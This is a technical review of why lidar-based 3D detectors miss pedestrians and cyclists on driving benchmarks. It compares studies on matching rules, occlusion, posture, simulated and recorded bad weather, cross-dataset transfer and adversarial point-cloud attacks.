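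The new labels also changed the scores of camera detectors. The AP of Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector that had not been trained on KITTI, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. Penquitt and colleagues think this is probably because many of its apparent false alarms were real objects. The AP of YOLOv8-L, which they had trained on the original KITTI labels, fell from 74.7 to 26.7, apparently because it had learned to leave out the kinds of object that the original annotators left out. A lidar detector trained on incomplete labels could learn to do the same, but the study did not test one.

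*Are Dense Labels Always Necessary for 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud?* links overlooked labels to crowding, occlusion and poor light. Crowded and partly hidden people are also hard for detectors to find, so the labels may be least reliable where researchers most need them.

Conversely, some labels mark a pedestrian where there is none. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found 85 such boxes in the KITTI labels. The benchmark counts a miss when a detector correctly reports no pedestrian at one of these boxes.

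## Benchmark counts of missed pedestrians and cyclists

The lidar detector TransFusion-L missed 15% of pedestrians on the nuScenes validation set in one study and 51% in another. The studies used different rules for what counts as detecting a pedestrian, and probably also for which pedestrians to include.

### Four outcomes for each labelled object

The higher miss rate comes from *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, in which Cao, Jaber and colleagues ran the lidar detector TransFusion-L and the camera detector StreamPETR separately on the same scenes. For each of 187,544 labelled objects, they recorded whether both detectors, only one or neither found it. Adding the "both" and "lidar only" columns gives the lidar detector's recall. All figures are percentages.

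| Objects | Both | Camera only | Lidar only | Neither | Lidar recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 28.4 | 13.7 | 20.8 | 37.1 | 49.2 |
| Bicycles | 21.3 | 14.2 | 18.5 | 46.0 | 39.8 |
| Traffic cones | 30.2 | 16.8 | 14.3 | 38.7 | 44.5 |
| Cars | 52.1 | 5.3 | 19.6 | 23.0 | 71.7 |
| Trucks | 46.5 | 2.9 | 24.2 | 26.4 | 70.7 |
| All classes, 0–10 m | 70.9 | 10.4 | 13.5 | 5.2 | 84.4 |
| All classes, 10–30 m | 46.2 | 11.3 | 22.8 | 19.7 | 69.0 |
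| All classes, 30–50 m | 30.2 | 7.7 | 26.9 | 35.2 | 57.1 |
| All classes, beyond 50 m | 19.1 | 3.8 | 18.8 | 58.3 | 37.9 |
| All objects | 37.8 | 8.6 | 22.4 | 31.2 | 60.2 |

The lidar detector found about half of the pedestrians and 40% of the bicycles, compared with 72% of the cars. The camera detector found about a quarter of the pedestrians and bicycles that the lidar detector missed, so at least those were not completely hidden from the car. The nuScenes bicycle class includes parked bicycles, so the bicycle figure does not measure recall for cyclists.

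Part of the gap between people and cars comes from the matching rule. An object counts as found if the IoU between a predicted box and its label, seen from above, is more than 0.3. A box of the right size and heading can therefore be off sideways by up to 54% of the object's width, which is 86 cm for a car 1.6 m wide, 38 cm for a pedestrian 0.7 m wide and 32 cm for a bicycle 0.6 m wide. A bicycle box in the right place but turned by 90° also fails, because its IoU is about 0.2. The rule as described does not mention class, so a pedestrian overlapped by a predicted bicycle box may count as found.

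Small objects also tend to get less accurate boxes. Cui and colleagues tested two detectors on roadside data from a 128-beam scanner. For objects up to 20 m away, the average IoU was 73% and 81% for bicycles, compared with 87% and 91% for SUVs.

Cao and colleagues then trained a model to predict the four outcomes from each object's distance, number of lidar points, class, size, direction and visibility. Distant objects with few points were harder to detect than the separate effects of distance and point count would predict. This interaction was strong, scoring 0.087 on their scale, compared with 0.049 for the whole effect of viewing direction. Both detectors missed 82% of distant pedestrians with few lidar points, compared with 31% of all objects. Because the model predicts the results of both detectors, the interaction partly reflects how small distant people are in the camera image.

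The team also checked about 19,000 objects from KITTI and 191,000 from Waymo, but it reports only some of the outcomes for them:

| Found only by the camera detector | nuScenes | KITTI | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 13.7% | 11.2% | 14.8% |
| Cars | 5.3% | 3.8% | 5.1% |

Under these rules, the lidar detectors missed at least 11% of pedestrians on KITTI and 15% on Waymo. The full miss rates must be higher, because they also include people neither detector found. The checks support the finding that lidar detectors miss more pedestrians than cars among objects that a camera detector can find. They don't show whether lidar recall for pedestrians is close to 49% on KITTI or Waymo. The patterns by distance come mainly from nuScenes, but on all three datasets the most important factor was point count within 10 m and distance beyond 50 m.

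### Why the same detector found 85% of pedestrians in another study

Kuznietsov and colleagues tested three lidar detectors on the same nuScenes validation set: TransFusion-L, PointPillars and Megvii, a voxel detector from 2019. The last column is calculated from the recall and precision.

| Detector | Confidence threshold | Recall | Precision | False boxes per 100 labelled pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
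| PointPillars | 0.25 | 63% | 71% | 26 |
| Megvii | 0.27 | 72% | 88% | 10 |
| TransFusion-L | 0.14 | 85% | 82% | 19 |

TransFusion-L missed the fewest people but produced almost twice as many false boxes as Megvii. Part of this difference depends on the confidence thresholds.

The two studies of TransFusion-L differ in at least two settings, and probably in a third:

| | Kuznietsov and colleagues | Cao and colleagues |
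|---|---|---|
| Match | centre within 2 m and right class | IoU above 0.3, seen from above |
| Minimum confidence | 0.14 | 0.3 |
| Pedestrians counted | probably only those in the official scoring | apparently all labelled pedestrians |
| Pedestrian recall | 85% | 49% |

Suppose the detector puts a pedestrian box half a metre from a person's true position, with a confidence of 0.5. The study that uses the 2 m rule counts the person as found, while the study that uses the overlap rule counts the person as missed. The same happens if the box is perfectly placed but has a confidence of 0.2.

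Cao and colleagues appear to have applied no exclusions, because their object count is only 16 higher than the 187,528 labelled boxes that *Far3Det* (Gupta, Kanjani and colleagues, 2022) counts in the same validation set. About 16% of these boxes contain no lidar points in the current sweep, and 10% contain none even when ten sweeps are combined. The percentages in the first table also imply that roughly a fifth of the objects Cao and colleagues counted are more than 50 m away. According to the count in *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation*, the official scoring would have excluded about 35% of all objects, including those beyond 50 m and those with neither lidar nor radar returns.

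Kuznietsov and colleagues do not specify whether they applied these exclusions, but their result suggests they did. If they had counted every labelled pedestrian, and 10% had no returns in ten sweeps, TransFusion-L would have needed to find 94% of the rest to reach a recall of 85%, which would be remarkably high for a group that includes people 60 m away with a single return.

The exclusions alone probably can't explain the gap. If they removed 35% of pedestrians and the detector had missed all of them, its recall on the rest would be 76% under the stricter rules. To explain the whole gap, the exclusions would have to remove 42% of pedestrians, all of them missed by the detector. The excluded share of pedestrians could exceed 35%, because scoring stops at 40 m for pedestrians and at 50 m for cars. But the detector found more than half of all objects between 30 and 50 m, so it probably found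 some of the excluded pedestrians. The matching rule and confidence threshold must therefore account for much of the gap.

A tight position limit does not always produce low recall. *Improving 3D Object Detection for Pedestrians with Virtual Multi-View Synthesis Orientation Estimation* (2019) tested SECOND, an early lidar detector, on KITTI pedestrians at the moderate level. SECOND found 80% of them to within 0.3 m in each horizontal direction. The test used a 64-beam scanner, excluded the most heavily hidden people and kept the 16 highest-scoring pedestrian boxes in each scene, whatever their confidence. All three differences from the nuScenes test with the overlap rule favour higher recall.

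Cao and colleagues repeated their analysis with IoU limits of 0.25 and 0.5 and confidence thresholds of 0.2 and 0.4. They report that the main patterns stayed similar but do not report how recall changed, so the separate effects of the two settings remain unknown. Scoring the same TransFusion-L boxes under both sets of rules would answer the question.

The 85% figure is more useful for judging whether a car can detect that a person is nearby, because a box half a metre out of place still warns of a real person. But it probably leaves out distant people and people with no lidar returns, and under the 2 m rule a box on a pole or another person nearby can count as a detection of someone the detector missed. The 49% figure includes distant and hidden people but also counts many usable detections as misses.

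### Separating distance from occlusion

Lidar recall falls from 84% within 10 m to 38% beyond 50 m, because distant objects produce fewer returns and are more often occluded by traffic, trees and people, which reduces the returns further.

Gupta and colleagues separated occlusion from distance as the cause when an object had no lidar points. They counted an object as hidden if another labelled object at least 5 m in front of it overlapped it enough in the camera image, or if there were lidar points at least 10 m in front of it. By this test, about two thirds of the objects without lidar points were hidden. The remaining third, about 5% of all labelled objects, were in plain view but too far away to produce a return.

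Almost half of the objects beyond 50 m have no lidar returns in the current sweep. If TransFusion-L found only objects with returns, its 38% recall at this distance means it found roughly three quarters of them. That share is lower if it also found objects through returns in earlier sweeps. Either way, much of the drop in recall at long range comes from objects the scanner did not measure in the current sweep, which a better detector could not recover from that sweep alone.

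The labels are also less complete at long range. Gupta and colleagues checked 20 random frames from each of the 150 validation scenes for unlabelled objects beyond 50 m. They removed every scene with a frame missing more than two such labels, which left 38 scenes. The 38% recall therefore covers only distant objects that annotators noticed. If annotators overlooked the same faint or partly hidden objects that detectors miss, the true recall at this distance is lower.

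Kuznietsov and colleagues found that all three lidar detectors missed more pedestrians when occlusion was greater. They measured occlusion in four levels by the share of a person's box visible in the camera images, which only approximates what is visible to the lidar. Distance affected the lidar detectors less than camera detectors, and among the lidar detectors it affected Megvii most. This seems to conflict with the steep decline in the first table, but if the study used the official 40 m scoring limit for pedestrians, it left out the distances at which recall falls furthest.

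The number of lidar points on a pedestrian or cyclist depends on distance, occlusion, body size and surface. *Understanding the Domain Gap in LiDAR Object Detection Networks* (2022) found that recall generally rises with the average number of points on an object. It also found that training on data from a higher-resolution scanner did not help a detector used with a different scanner. Detectors did best when trained and tested with the same scanner, so the number of points needed to detect an object depends partly on the training data.

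Looking at one factor alone can be misleading. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (Yang and Bos, 2026) tested five lidar detectors on two winter datasets and found that recall for cars improved as snowfall increased. The falling snow itself made detection harder, since removing it from the scans raised AP on one dataset. But cars in heavier snowfall had more lidar points on them. Yang and Bos attribute this largely to snow lying on the cars, which enlarges them and scatters light back at angles where smooth paint would reflect it away.

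Comparing detectors in light and heavy snowfall would wrongly suggest that falling snow helps them. Yang and Bos did not study pedestrians, but any comparison of groups of people has the same problem if one group is nearer, less hidden or larger than the other.

### Posture and motion

The nuScenes labels record whether each pedestrian is moving, standing, or sitting or lying down. Kuznietsov and colleagues found that lidar detectors missed people who were standing, sitting or lying more often than people who were moving. PointPillars depended most on motion. The study shows the strength of these relationships in bar charts but does not give recall for each group.

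Kuznietsov and colleagues suggest posture as a cause, because earlier work found that the number and strength of lidar returns vary with a person's pose. This is a good explanation for people sitting or lying down, whose outline is lower than a typical pedestrian's. It is less convincing for people standing, who have almost the same height and width as people walking.

Motion more likely explains the difference between standing and walking pedestrians. In combined sweeps, a walking person's returns spread along their path, and a detector could learn to treat this spread as evidence of a person. Testing the same detectors on single sweeps would help check this, because the difference should shrink if they rely on motion.

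Other differences between the groups could also contribute. People who stand still may more often be in a group, close to a wall or behind a parked car. The study includes occlusion as a factor but not the number of lidar points, which was the most important factor for cars in both of Yang and Bos's datasets. The apparent effect of posture may therefore be partly due to the number of lidar points.

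#### Three ways to measure the influence of a factor

To rank the factors, Kuznietsov and colleagues used three statistics.

**Rank correlation** (Kendall's tau) measures whether detection becomes steadily more or less likely as a factor increases. Suppose a detector misses two pedestrians, who move at 0 and 1.0 m/s, and finds three others, who move at 0.2, 1.4 and 1.6 m/s. Pairing each found pedestrian with each missed one gives six pairs. The found pedestrian is faster in five of them and slower in one. In its simplest form, tau is the difference between these two counts divided by the total number of pairs among the five pedestrians, including pairs with the same outcome, which gives (5 − 1) / 10 = 0.4. A tau of zero can mean that the factor has no effect, or that its effects in different directions cancel out.

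**Mutual information** measures how much knowing a factor reduces uncertainty about the outcome:

I(outcome; factor) = H(outcome) − H(outcome | factor)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Suppose half of the pedestrians are walking and half are standing, and a detector finds 90% of those walking and 50% of those standing. The uncertainty about whether it found a given person is 0.88 bits if the group is unknown and 0.73 bits on average if it is known, so the mutual information is 0.15 bits. Mutual information also captures effects that rise and then fall, but it does not show their direction.

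**Shapley values** divide a model's prediction among its inputs. Kuznietsov and colleagues trained a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, to predict whether a detector would find each pedestrian. A factor's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction from adding that factor's value, taken over every possible order of adding the factors. If the predicted chance of detection is 70% with no factors known, and 90% with speed, posture or both, the first factor added raises the prediction by 20 points and the second adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each factor 10 points. Closely related factors can therefore each look less important than they would alone.

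The three measures gave partly different results for the lidar detectors:

| Factor | Rank correlation | Mutual information | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posture and speed | strong, especially for PointPillars | strong, especially for PointPillars | strong for Megvii and TransFusion-L, weak for PointPillars |
| Occlusion | clear effect | strong, but weaker for PointPillars | strong for Megvii and TransFusion-L, weak for PointPillars |
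| Heading and size of the box | weak | relatively strong | mostly weak, except length for PointPillars |
| Apparent size from the car | weaker than for cameras | weaker than for cameras | strong for Megvii and TransFusion-L |

The difference for heading and box size may arise because rank correlation can't capture a relationship that rises and falls. For example, a detector may find people well from the front and back but less well from the side, so detection would rise and fall as the heading changes.

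The results for PointPillars conflict more seriously. By the first two measures, it was the detector most sensitive to posture and speed, yet these factors had low Shapley values. The length of the person's box had the highest Shapley value, followed by distance and location.

Box length may partly indicate whether a person is moving. According to *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025), a person's box stays the same size throughout a recording, so a box that fits someone in mid-stride may be longer than one for a person who only stands. The random forest could then use length instead of the motion label. Kuznietsov and colleagues did not test this explanation.

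Wind direction and dew point also had moderate Shapley values for PointPillars, although neither is a likely direct cause of missed pedestrians. The validation set has only 150 scenes, each 20 seconds long, and the weather values stay constant within a scene. The random forest may have used them to identify particular scenes in which PointPillars did well or badly. Kuznietsov and colleagues warn that two equally accurate models can rely on different factors, so Shapley values do not establish causes.

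The link between motion and detection is the most consistent of these findings. It appears in all three analyses for Megvii and TransFusion-L and in two for PointPillars. But the study does not show how much of the link comes from motion itself, or how many more standing people than moving ones the detectors miss.

### Children, wheelchair users and people in groups

No one appears to have published the recall of a car-mounted lidar detector for children. The AP of 0.1 for children that Peri and colleagues measured can't be used instead, because it counts children as missed when the detector labelled them as adults. The official nuScenes class "pedestrian" includes adults, so its results can hide a low recall for children.

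Children are likely to be harder to detect than adults because they are shorter. A child 1.1 m tall is about 64% as tall as the standard pedestrian anchor and produces correspondingly fewer rows of lidar returns. A parked car also hides more of a child's body than an adult's.

Kuznietsov and colleagues included pedestrian category (child, adult, worker or police officer) among their factors, but they do not list it among the important ones. This is weak evidence that children are as easy to detect as adults, because a small group has little effect on a correlation over all pedestrians. If 1% of pedestrians were children and a detector found 40% of them but 85% of everyone else, the tie-corrected rank correlation between being a child and being missed would be only 0.12. A nine-percentage-point difference in detection rate between two equally large groups would produce about the same correlation.

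The evidence is even weaker for wheelchair users, because the official nuScenes scoring leaves out wheelchairs. The higher miss rate for people who are sitting or lying suggests that detectors may also miss wheelchair users more often. But a wheelchair user may be moving, and the chair adds lidar returns and changes the outline. A separate count of missed wheelchair users would be needed to tell whether these differences outweigh the effect of sitting.

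Groups are difficult to study because other people or objects can hide a person, and most lidar benchmarks don't separate the two cases. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2022) separate them for camera detectors in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*. They calculate what covers the hidden part of each pedestrian, using images in which annotators have outlined every person and object. Panoptic nuScenes, an extension of nuScenes with a label for every lidar point, could support a similar analysis for lidar.

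Such a study would need a stricter matching rule than the usual 2 m. If three people stand within a metre of each other and the detector produces only two boxes, the 2 m rule can't reliably show which person the detector missed.

### Why these are not the miss rates of a car on the road

Benchmark recall counts each person again in every labelled frame, so it doesn't show whether a detector misses everyone occasionally or the same few people continuously. The difference matters because a deployed car follows people over time. The nuScenes annotators labelled two frames a second, so a pedestrian in view for two seconds appears in four labelled frames. If a detector missed 15% of people in each frame, it would miss about one person in 2,000 in all four frames if the misses were independent, but about one in seven if it missed the same people each time.

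The truth is probably between these extremes. A person who is standing still or behind a parked car usually stays that way for several frames, so misses are likely to come in consecutive frames. Fong and colleagues describe two nuScenes measures of this, the time until a tracking program first detects an object and the longest gap in its track. They argue that losing an object for several seconds is worse than losing it briefly many times. The two studies of TransFusion-L report neither measure.

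The nuScenes cars also had additional lidars to cover blind spots, but the team never released the data from these lidars because of quality problems. The missing data may help explain why TransFusion-L missed 16% of objects within 10 m. The camera detector found two thirds of those objects, so most were visible to at least one sensor. A robotaxi with several lidars, cameras and radar might detect many of the people that a detector with one 32-beam lidar misses.

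The confidence threshold is another difference. Kuznietsov and colleagues chose thresholds that weight recall and precision equally. A self-driving car developer could accept more false alarms to miss fewer people, or rely on other sensors to remove them. Fong and colleagues note that the tracking metrics do not explicitly cover the highest recall a system can reach, which would matter most to a developer who needs very few misses.

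Benchmark figures may also overstate recall on the road. Official scores exclude people with no lidar returns or no labels, and the weather in the nuScenes validation set is mild. Kuznietsov and colleagues found no temperature below 21.7 °C, no visibility below 6.3 km and no rainfall above 3.4 mm an hour in the set, so their finding that weather had little effect does not extend to fog, heavy rain or snow.

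Recall gives the same weight to a person in the car's path as to one on a distant pavement. Feifel and colleagues propose a separate miss rate for clearly visible pedestrians within the distance a car needs for emergency braking. They calculate this distance as 22 m for a car at 30 km/h, assuming a slippery road and a processing time of 0.4 seconds. The lidar studies do not report this miss rate. The nearest equivalents are the 84% recall within 10 m and 69% from 10 to 30 m, but these combine pedestrians with cars, trucks and traffic cones, include hidden objects and use the strict overlap rule.

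## Controlled tests that change the point cloud

In a controlled test, researchers run the same detector on an original scan and on a copy in which they have changed one property. If the detector finds a pedestrian 25 m away in the original but misses them after the researchers remove half of the points, the removal caused the miss, because distance, posture and clothing are the same in both runs.

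Comparing different recordings can't separate causes in this way. In Yang and Bos's winter data, for example, cars in heavier snowfall also had more returns. In *FIND*, Li, Hu and Duan (2026) say they altered KITTI scans for part of their analysis because a difference between nuScenes and KITTI could come from the streets instead of the scanners.

A detector trained only on complete scans may do badly on thinned ones because it has never seen any, so a controlled test does not show how much information a detector needs. Training on thinned scans might recover much of the lost performance.

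### Removing points

Golarits, Rozsa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Impact of Point Cloud Downsampling*, thinned the KITTI validation scans and ran them through a PointPillars model trained on complete scans. They chose the points to keep either by random sampling, which gives every point the same chance, or by farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly picks the point farthest from those already chosen and so spreads the points more evenly. The table gives the 3D AP at the moderate difficulty level.

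| Points kept | Sampling | Car | Pedestrian | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | | 76.5 | 46.3 | 61.1 |
| 1/2 | random | 68.5 | 40.4 | 48.2 |
| | farthest-point | 76.6 | 47.5 | 64.2 |
| 1/4 | random | 56.6 | 27.1 | 32.7 |
| | farthest-point | 73.6 | 38.9 | 60.2 |
| 1/8 | random | 41.8 | 17.9 | 17.1 |
| | farthest-point | 64.7 | 29.8 | 46.9 |
| 1/16 | random | 4.6 | 9.1 | 0.1 |
| | farthest-point | 43.5 | 11.9 | 20.9 |

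When only a random quarter of the points were kept, average precision (AP) fell by 26% for cars, 41% for pedestrians and 46% for cyclists. According to the formula for expected returns, doubling a person's distance from the sensor reduces their returns by the same factor.

In the second-to-last row, the detector had practically stopped finding pedestrians. Its pedestrian score is still 9.1 because the old 11-level AP gives one eleventh of full credit for a single correct box.

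Farthest-point sampling removed half of the points without lowering any of the three scores. It thins the scan most near the car, where points are densest, so distant people probably keep most of their returns. The total number of points in a scan is therefore a poor guide to how well a detector will find people. The method took almost 14 seconds per scan at this setting, which is too slow to use while driving.

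Golarits and colleagues also looked at example scans and report that the detector often confused classes even with half the points removed, and frequently labelled pedestrians as cyclists. They suggest that removing points blurs the gaps between neighbouring pedestrians, so several people can look like one larger object. This is the most direct evidence that sparser data cause this confusion, but the researchers did not count the cases.

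The scores partly support the observation. With a random half of the points, cyclist AP fell by 21% and pedestrian AP by 13%, as would happen if the detector put many new cyclist boxes on pedestrians. Missed or badly placed cyclists could produce the same drop. With farthest-point sampling, cyclist AP rose by three points, so the confusion can't have become much worse there. A count of pedestrians detected as cyclists would be easy to add, because each person appears in both versions of the scan.

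### Simulated weather and sensor faults

Several benchmarks apply simulated weather and sensor faults to existing datasets. An early one for lidar detectors was *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* (2022). The review *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a larger set of 27 corruptions of lidar and camera data, used to create KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C. Robo3D covers only lidar and has eight corruptions. According to *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (2026), these include fog, snow, wet ground and crosstalk between lidars. *MultiCorrupt* (2024) adds corruptions at several severity levels to nuScenes to test detectors that combine lidar and cameras.

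The names can mislead. Robo3D also has versions called KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, so two papers that report "KITTI-C" scores may have used different corruptions.

Recent results on these benchmarks are of little use for judging how well detectors find people. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) uses the 27 corruptions but reports results only for cars on KITTI-C and only the average over all classes on nuScenes-C. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) also reports class averages for its corrupted nuScenes data. An average over ten classes can hide a large loss in one of them. If pedestrian AP fell by 30 points and AP for each of the other nine classes fell by five, mAP would fall by only 7.5 points.

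Recent results for the eight Robo3D corruptions are also for cars. Li, Hu and Duan trained SECOND-IoU, a variant of SECOND, on normal KITTI scans and tested it on corrupted ones. The last column shows the score after their program adapted the detector to the corrupted scans without using labels.

| Corruption | Light | Moderate | Heavy | Heavy, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 88.4 | 79.1 | 76.0 | 78.2 |
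| Crosstalk | 88.1 | 78.3 | 75.2 | 76.9 |
| Fog | 84.5 | 72.4 | 67.7 | 71.3 |
| Snow | 71.3 | 64.1 | 59.3 | 64.9 |
| Missing beams | 75.4 | 57.5 | 53.9 | 58.0 |
| Different scanner | 68.0 | 47.2 | 41.2 | 46.2 |
| Motion blur | 43.5 | 39.5 | 38.8 | 43.0 |
| Incomplete echoes | 48.1 | 30.4 | 27.5 | 38.5 |

Simulated heavy rain and fog harmed detection less than missing beams, motion blur or incomplete echoes did. Detection of people could suffer more than detection of cars, since people produce fewer lidar returns, but these results can't confirm it.

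Incomplete echoes, where the scanner fails to register part of the reflected light, caused the lowest scores under heavy corruption. Of the eight corruptions, this is the closest to a dark or wet object that sends back almost nothing, like the black car in the rain earlier. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection*, the source of that example, simulates such objects by dropping the points inside a labelled box "with a probability of 0.5". This could mean that each point has an even chance of disappearing, which would leave a pedestrian at 25 m with about 48 of 95 returns. It could also mean that half of the objects lose all their points. Only the second reading resembles the black car, and it leaves any lidar-only detector with no points from the object in that scan.

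*Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) covers three object classes on the driving datasets KITTI and ONCE. Han, Shen and colleagues paired each training scan with a copy corrupted by simulated rain, snow, noise, or added or missing points. Training on both versions, in order of how strongly the corruption changed the detections, raised AP under corruption by an average of four points over the original detectors. They also made the networks smaller, so extra capacity does not explain the gain. But improvements in simulated rain may not carry over to real rain.

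Their measure of how much a corruption changes the detections also responds to class confusion. It combines the boxes of seven detectors and pairs boxes of the same class in the two versions of a scan if their IoU from above is at least 0.5. The score is

u = mean change in confidence + mean of (1 − IoU) + 0.5 × (1 − M / Z)

Here M is the number of pairs, and Z is the sum, over all classes, of the larger of the two box counts. Suppose the detectors find three pedestrians in the clean scan, and one of them gets a cyclist box in the corrupted scan. Then M is 2, Z is 3 + 1 = 4, and the last bracket is 0.5. If the third pedestrian had no box in the corrupted scan, Z would be 3 and the bracket 0.33. A changed label counts for more than a lost box, but the total does not show which occurred.

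A fully simulated scene gives even more control, because researchers can set the weather, the traffic and the scanner. In *Simulation-Based Performance Evaluation of 3D Object Detection Methods with Deep Learning*, Patel and Jung (2024) used the driving simulator CARLA to create a motorway scene in 21 combinations of weather and time of day. They built it for a type of safety analysis known as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), which deals with hazards that arise from a system's limitations when nothing has broken. They then tested detectors trained on KITTI on the resulting 547 frames.

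The study includes only cars, so its results don't cover pedestrians or cyclists. The results aren't separated by weather, so readers can't tell whether rain mattered. Patel and Jung also chose light-coloured cars to make them easier for the lidar to detect, which leaves out the dark objects that lidar has trouble detecting in real rain.

Its scores are hard to interpret even for cars. SECOND had an AP of 81 at an IoU threshold of 0.7 with one software library, but found only 37% of objects at the easier threshold of 0.5 with another. AP can't be higher than recall on the same objects, so the two libraries must have counted different objects or run different versions of the detector.

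### Recorded fog, rain and snow

The clearest evidence on confusion between people and poles in bad weather comes from segmentation, which labels every point instead of drawing boxes around objects. In *Adaptive Augmentation-Aware Latent Learning for Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained segmentation networks on normal-weather scans from SemanticKITTI and tested them on scans from SemanticSTF recorded in fog, rain and snow. They report that bad weather worsens the confusion of people with poles and signs, which they attribute to occlusion, varied postures and the small number of points on distant people.

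They also found that networks confuse largely the same classes in normal and bad weather, so weather seems to strengthen existing confusions more than it creates new ones.

Segmentation scores also use IoU, but they compare sets of points. The IoU for people is the number of points correctly labelled "person" divided by the number of points that are on a person, are labelled "person", or both. If 100 points lie on people, and the network labels 70 of them "person" and 30 "pole", and also labels 20 pole points "person", the IoU is 70 / 120, or 58%.

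| Class | Trained in normal weather | With the new training method | Trained on the bad-weather data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 45.8 | 45.3 | 69.6 |
| Bicyclist | 8.3 | 24.0 | 39.0 |
| Pole | 25.3 | 32.6 | 50.1 |
| Tree trunk | 33.9 | 42.9 | 52.0 |
| Traffic sign | 12.7 | 41.8 | 61.7 |
| Car | 67.1 | 88.3 | 89.4 |
| Average of 19 classes | 31.4 | 41.3 | 54.7 |

The network trained on bad-weather data scored 24 points higher on people than the one trained on normal-weather data. So the bad-weather scans still contain much of the information needed to recognise people, but the network trained on normal weather had not learned to use it. The new training method greatly improved the scores for cars and signs but not for people. An earlier method in the same comparison reached 55.4 for people, so that score can be improved too.

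These percentages can't be converted into rates of missed or mislabelled pedestrians. Labelling a third of a person's points "pole" lowers the IoU, but a box detector might still find that person. A box detector may also put a pedestrian box on a pole when only a few of the pole's points look like a person.

#### How realistic is simulated weather?

Li, Li and colleagues also tested their networks on simulated corruption. The network trained in normal weather scored 62.7 on ordinary scans, 53.0 on the simulated corruption and 31.4 on recorded bad weather. A second type of network had a similar gap, scoring 52.5 on the simulated corruption and 28.1 on the recorded bad weather. Part of the gap arises because the two test sets show different streets. Even so, a good score on simulated corruption is weak evidence that a network will work well in real bad weather.

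The team simulated bad weather by randomly removing 20% to 80% of the points from training scans, shifting the rest by a few centimetres and making some milder changes. This raised the score on scans recorded in bad weather from 31.4 to 38.7, closing about a third of the gap to the network trained on bad-weather data.

Snow is harder to simulate. In the simulated tests, heavier snow steadily lowered the scores for cars, while Yang and Bos found the opposite trend in recall on recorded data. Han and colleagues describe their simulated snow as scattered light and returns from airborne flakes, so it does not appear to include snow lying on objects, the main reason for the trend in the recorded data.

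Simulated and recorded fog also gave different results. Heavier simulated fog lowered the car AP of SECOND-IoU by 17 points, but the segmentation network scored about the same in recorded dense fog (30.7) as in recorded light fog (30.1). The dense-fog and light-fog recordings contained different scenes, so the similar scores do not show that dense fog is harmless.

A fog chamber can combine real fog with a fixed scene. According to *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025), the DENSE dataset includes about 1,500 samples from such a chamber, labelled with 3D boxes, as well as road recordings with visibility of 20 to 100 m. Recording the same pedestrian, cyclist and pole with and without fog would directly test whether fog makes a detector confuse them.

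### A different city and scanner

Moving a detector to another dataset changes the scanner, the streets and the labelling rules at once, so it is a less controlled test than thinning a scan. But it is closer to what happens when a company brings its cars to a new city. Li, Hu and Duan report 3D AP for pedestrians and cyclists as well as cars, again with SECOND-IoU.

| Trained on | Tested on | Car | Pedestrian | Cyclist |
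|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | KITTI | 13.8 | 27.8 | 8.4 |
| nuScenes, then adapted | KITTI | 54.7 | 39.4 | 19.3 |
| Waymo | KITTI | 26.7 | 36.0 | 38.3 |
| Waymo, then adapted | KITTI | 67.1 | 47.9 | 52.2 |
| KITTI | KITTI | 73.5 | 41.3 | 60.3 |
| Waymo | nuScenes | 17.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waymo, then adapted | nuScenes | 19.7 | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| nuScenes | nuScenes | 34.9 | 18.9 | 11.7 |

On KITTI, the Waymo-trained detector's AP was 13% lower than a KITTI-trained detector's for pedestrians and 64% lower for cars. Much of the car loss comes from errors in box height or vertical position. When boxes were compared only from above, which ignores both, the Waymo-trained detector's car AP was 65.6, against 83.3 for the KITTI-trained detector.

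After adaptation, the Waymo-trained detector detected KITTI's pedestrians better than the one trained on KITTI. Waymo has far more labelled pedestrians, so a shortage of training examples probably limits KITTI-trained detectors more than the scanner does.

Cyclist detection transferred badly from nuScenes to KITTI, and adaptation helped little. One likely reason is that the nuScenes class includes parked bicycles, so the low score may reflect a mismatch in definitions as well as confusion with pedestrians.

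Pedestrian AP fell by 96% in the move from Waymo to nuScenes. Waymo scans have about five times as many points, so sparsity is an obvious possible cause. When Golarits and colleagues randomly removed seven eighths of the points from KITTI scans, PointPillars lost 61% of its pedestrian AP. The detectors and datasets differ, so the two figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that randomly thinned scans understate the effect of a real change of scanner. A 32-beam scanner leaves wide gaps between rows of points, whereas random thinning leaves points scattered over the whole body. Differences in streets and labelling rules probably add to the loss.

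Changes in scanner and weather can also compound each other. On heavily corrupted KITTI scans, the detector trained on Waymo averaged 14.4 AP for cars, compared with 55.0 for the one trained on KITTI.

### Scans altered to cause errors

An adversarial attack searches for small changes to a scan that make a detector fail. In *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026) ran five such attacks on two older and two newer detectors. They grouped pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists as safety-critical classes. The table gives the share of AP that each detector lost on nuScenes.

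| Detector | Design | Cars, average loss | Cars, worst attack | Safety-critical, average loss | Safety-critical, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | voxels | 20% | 66% | 36% | 86% |
| FocalFormer3D | voxels, transformer | 17% | 39% | 36% | 82% |
| PillarNeSt | pillars, newer network | 17% | 32% | 31% | 55% |
| PointPillars | pillars | 26% | 85% | 21% | 37% |

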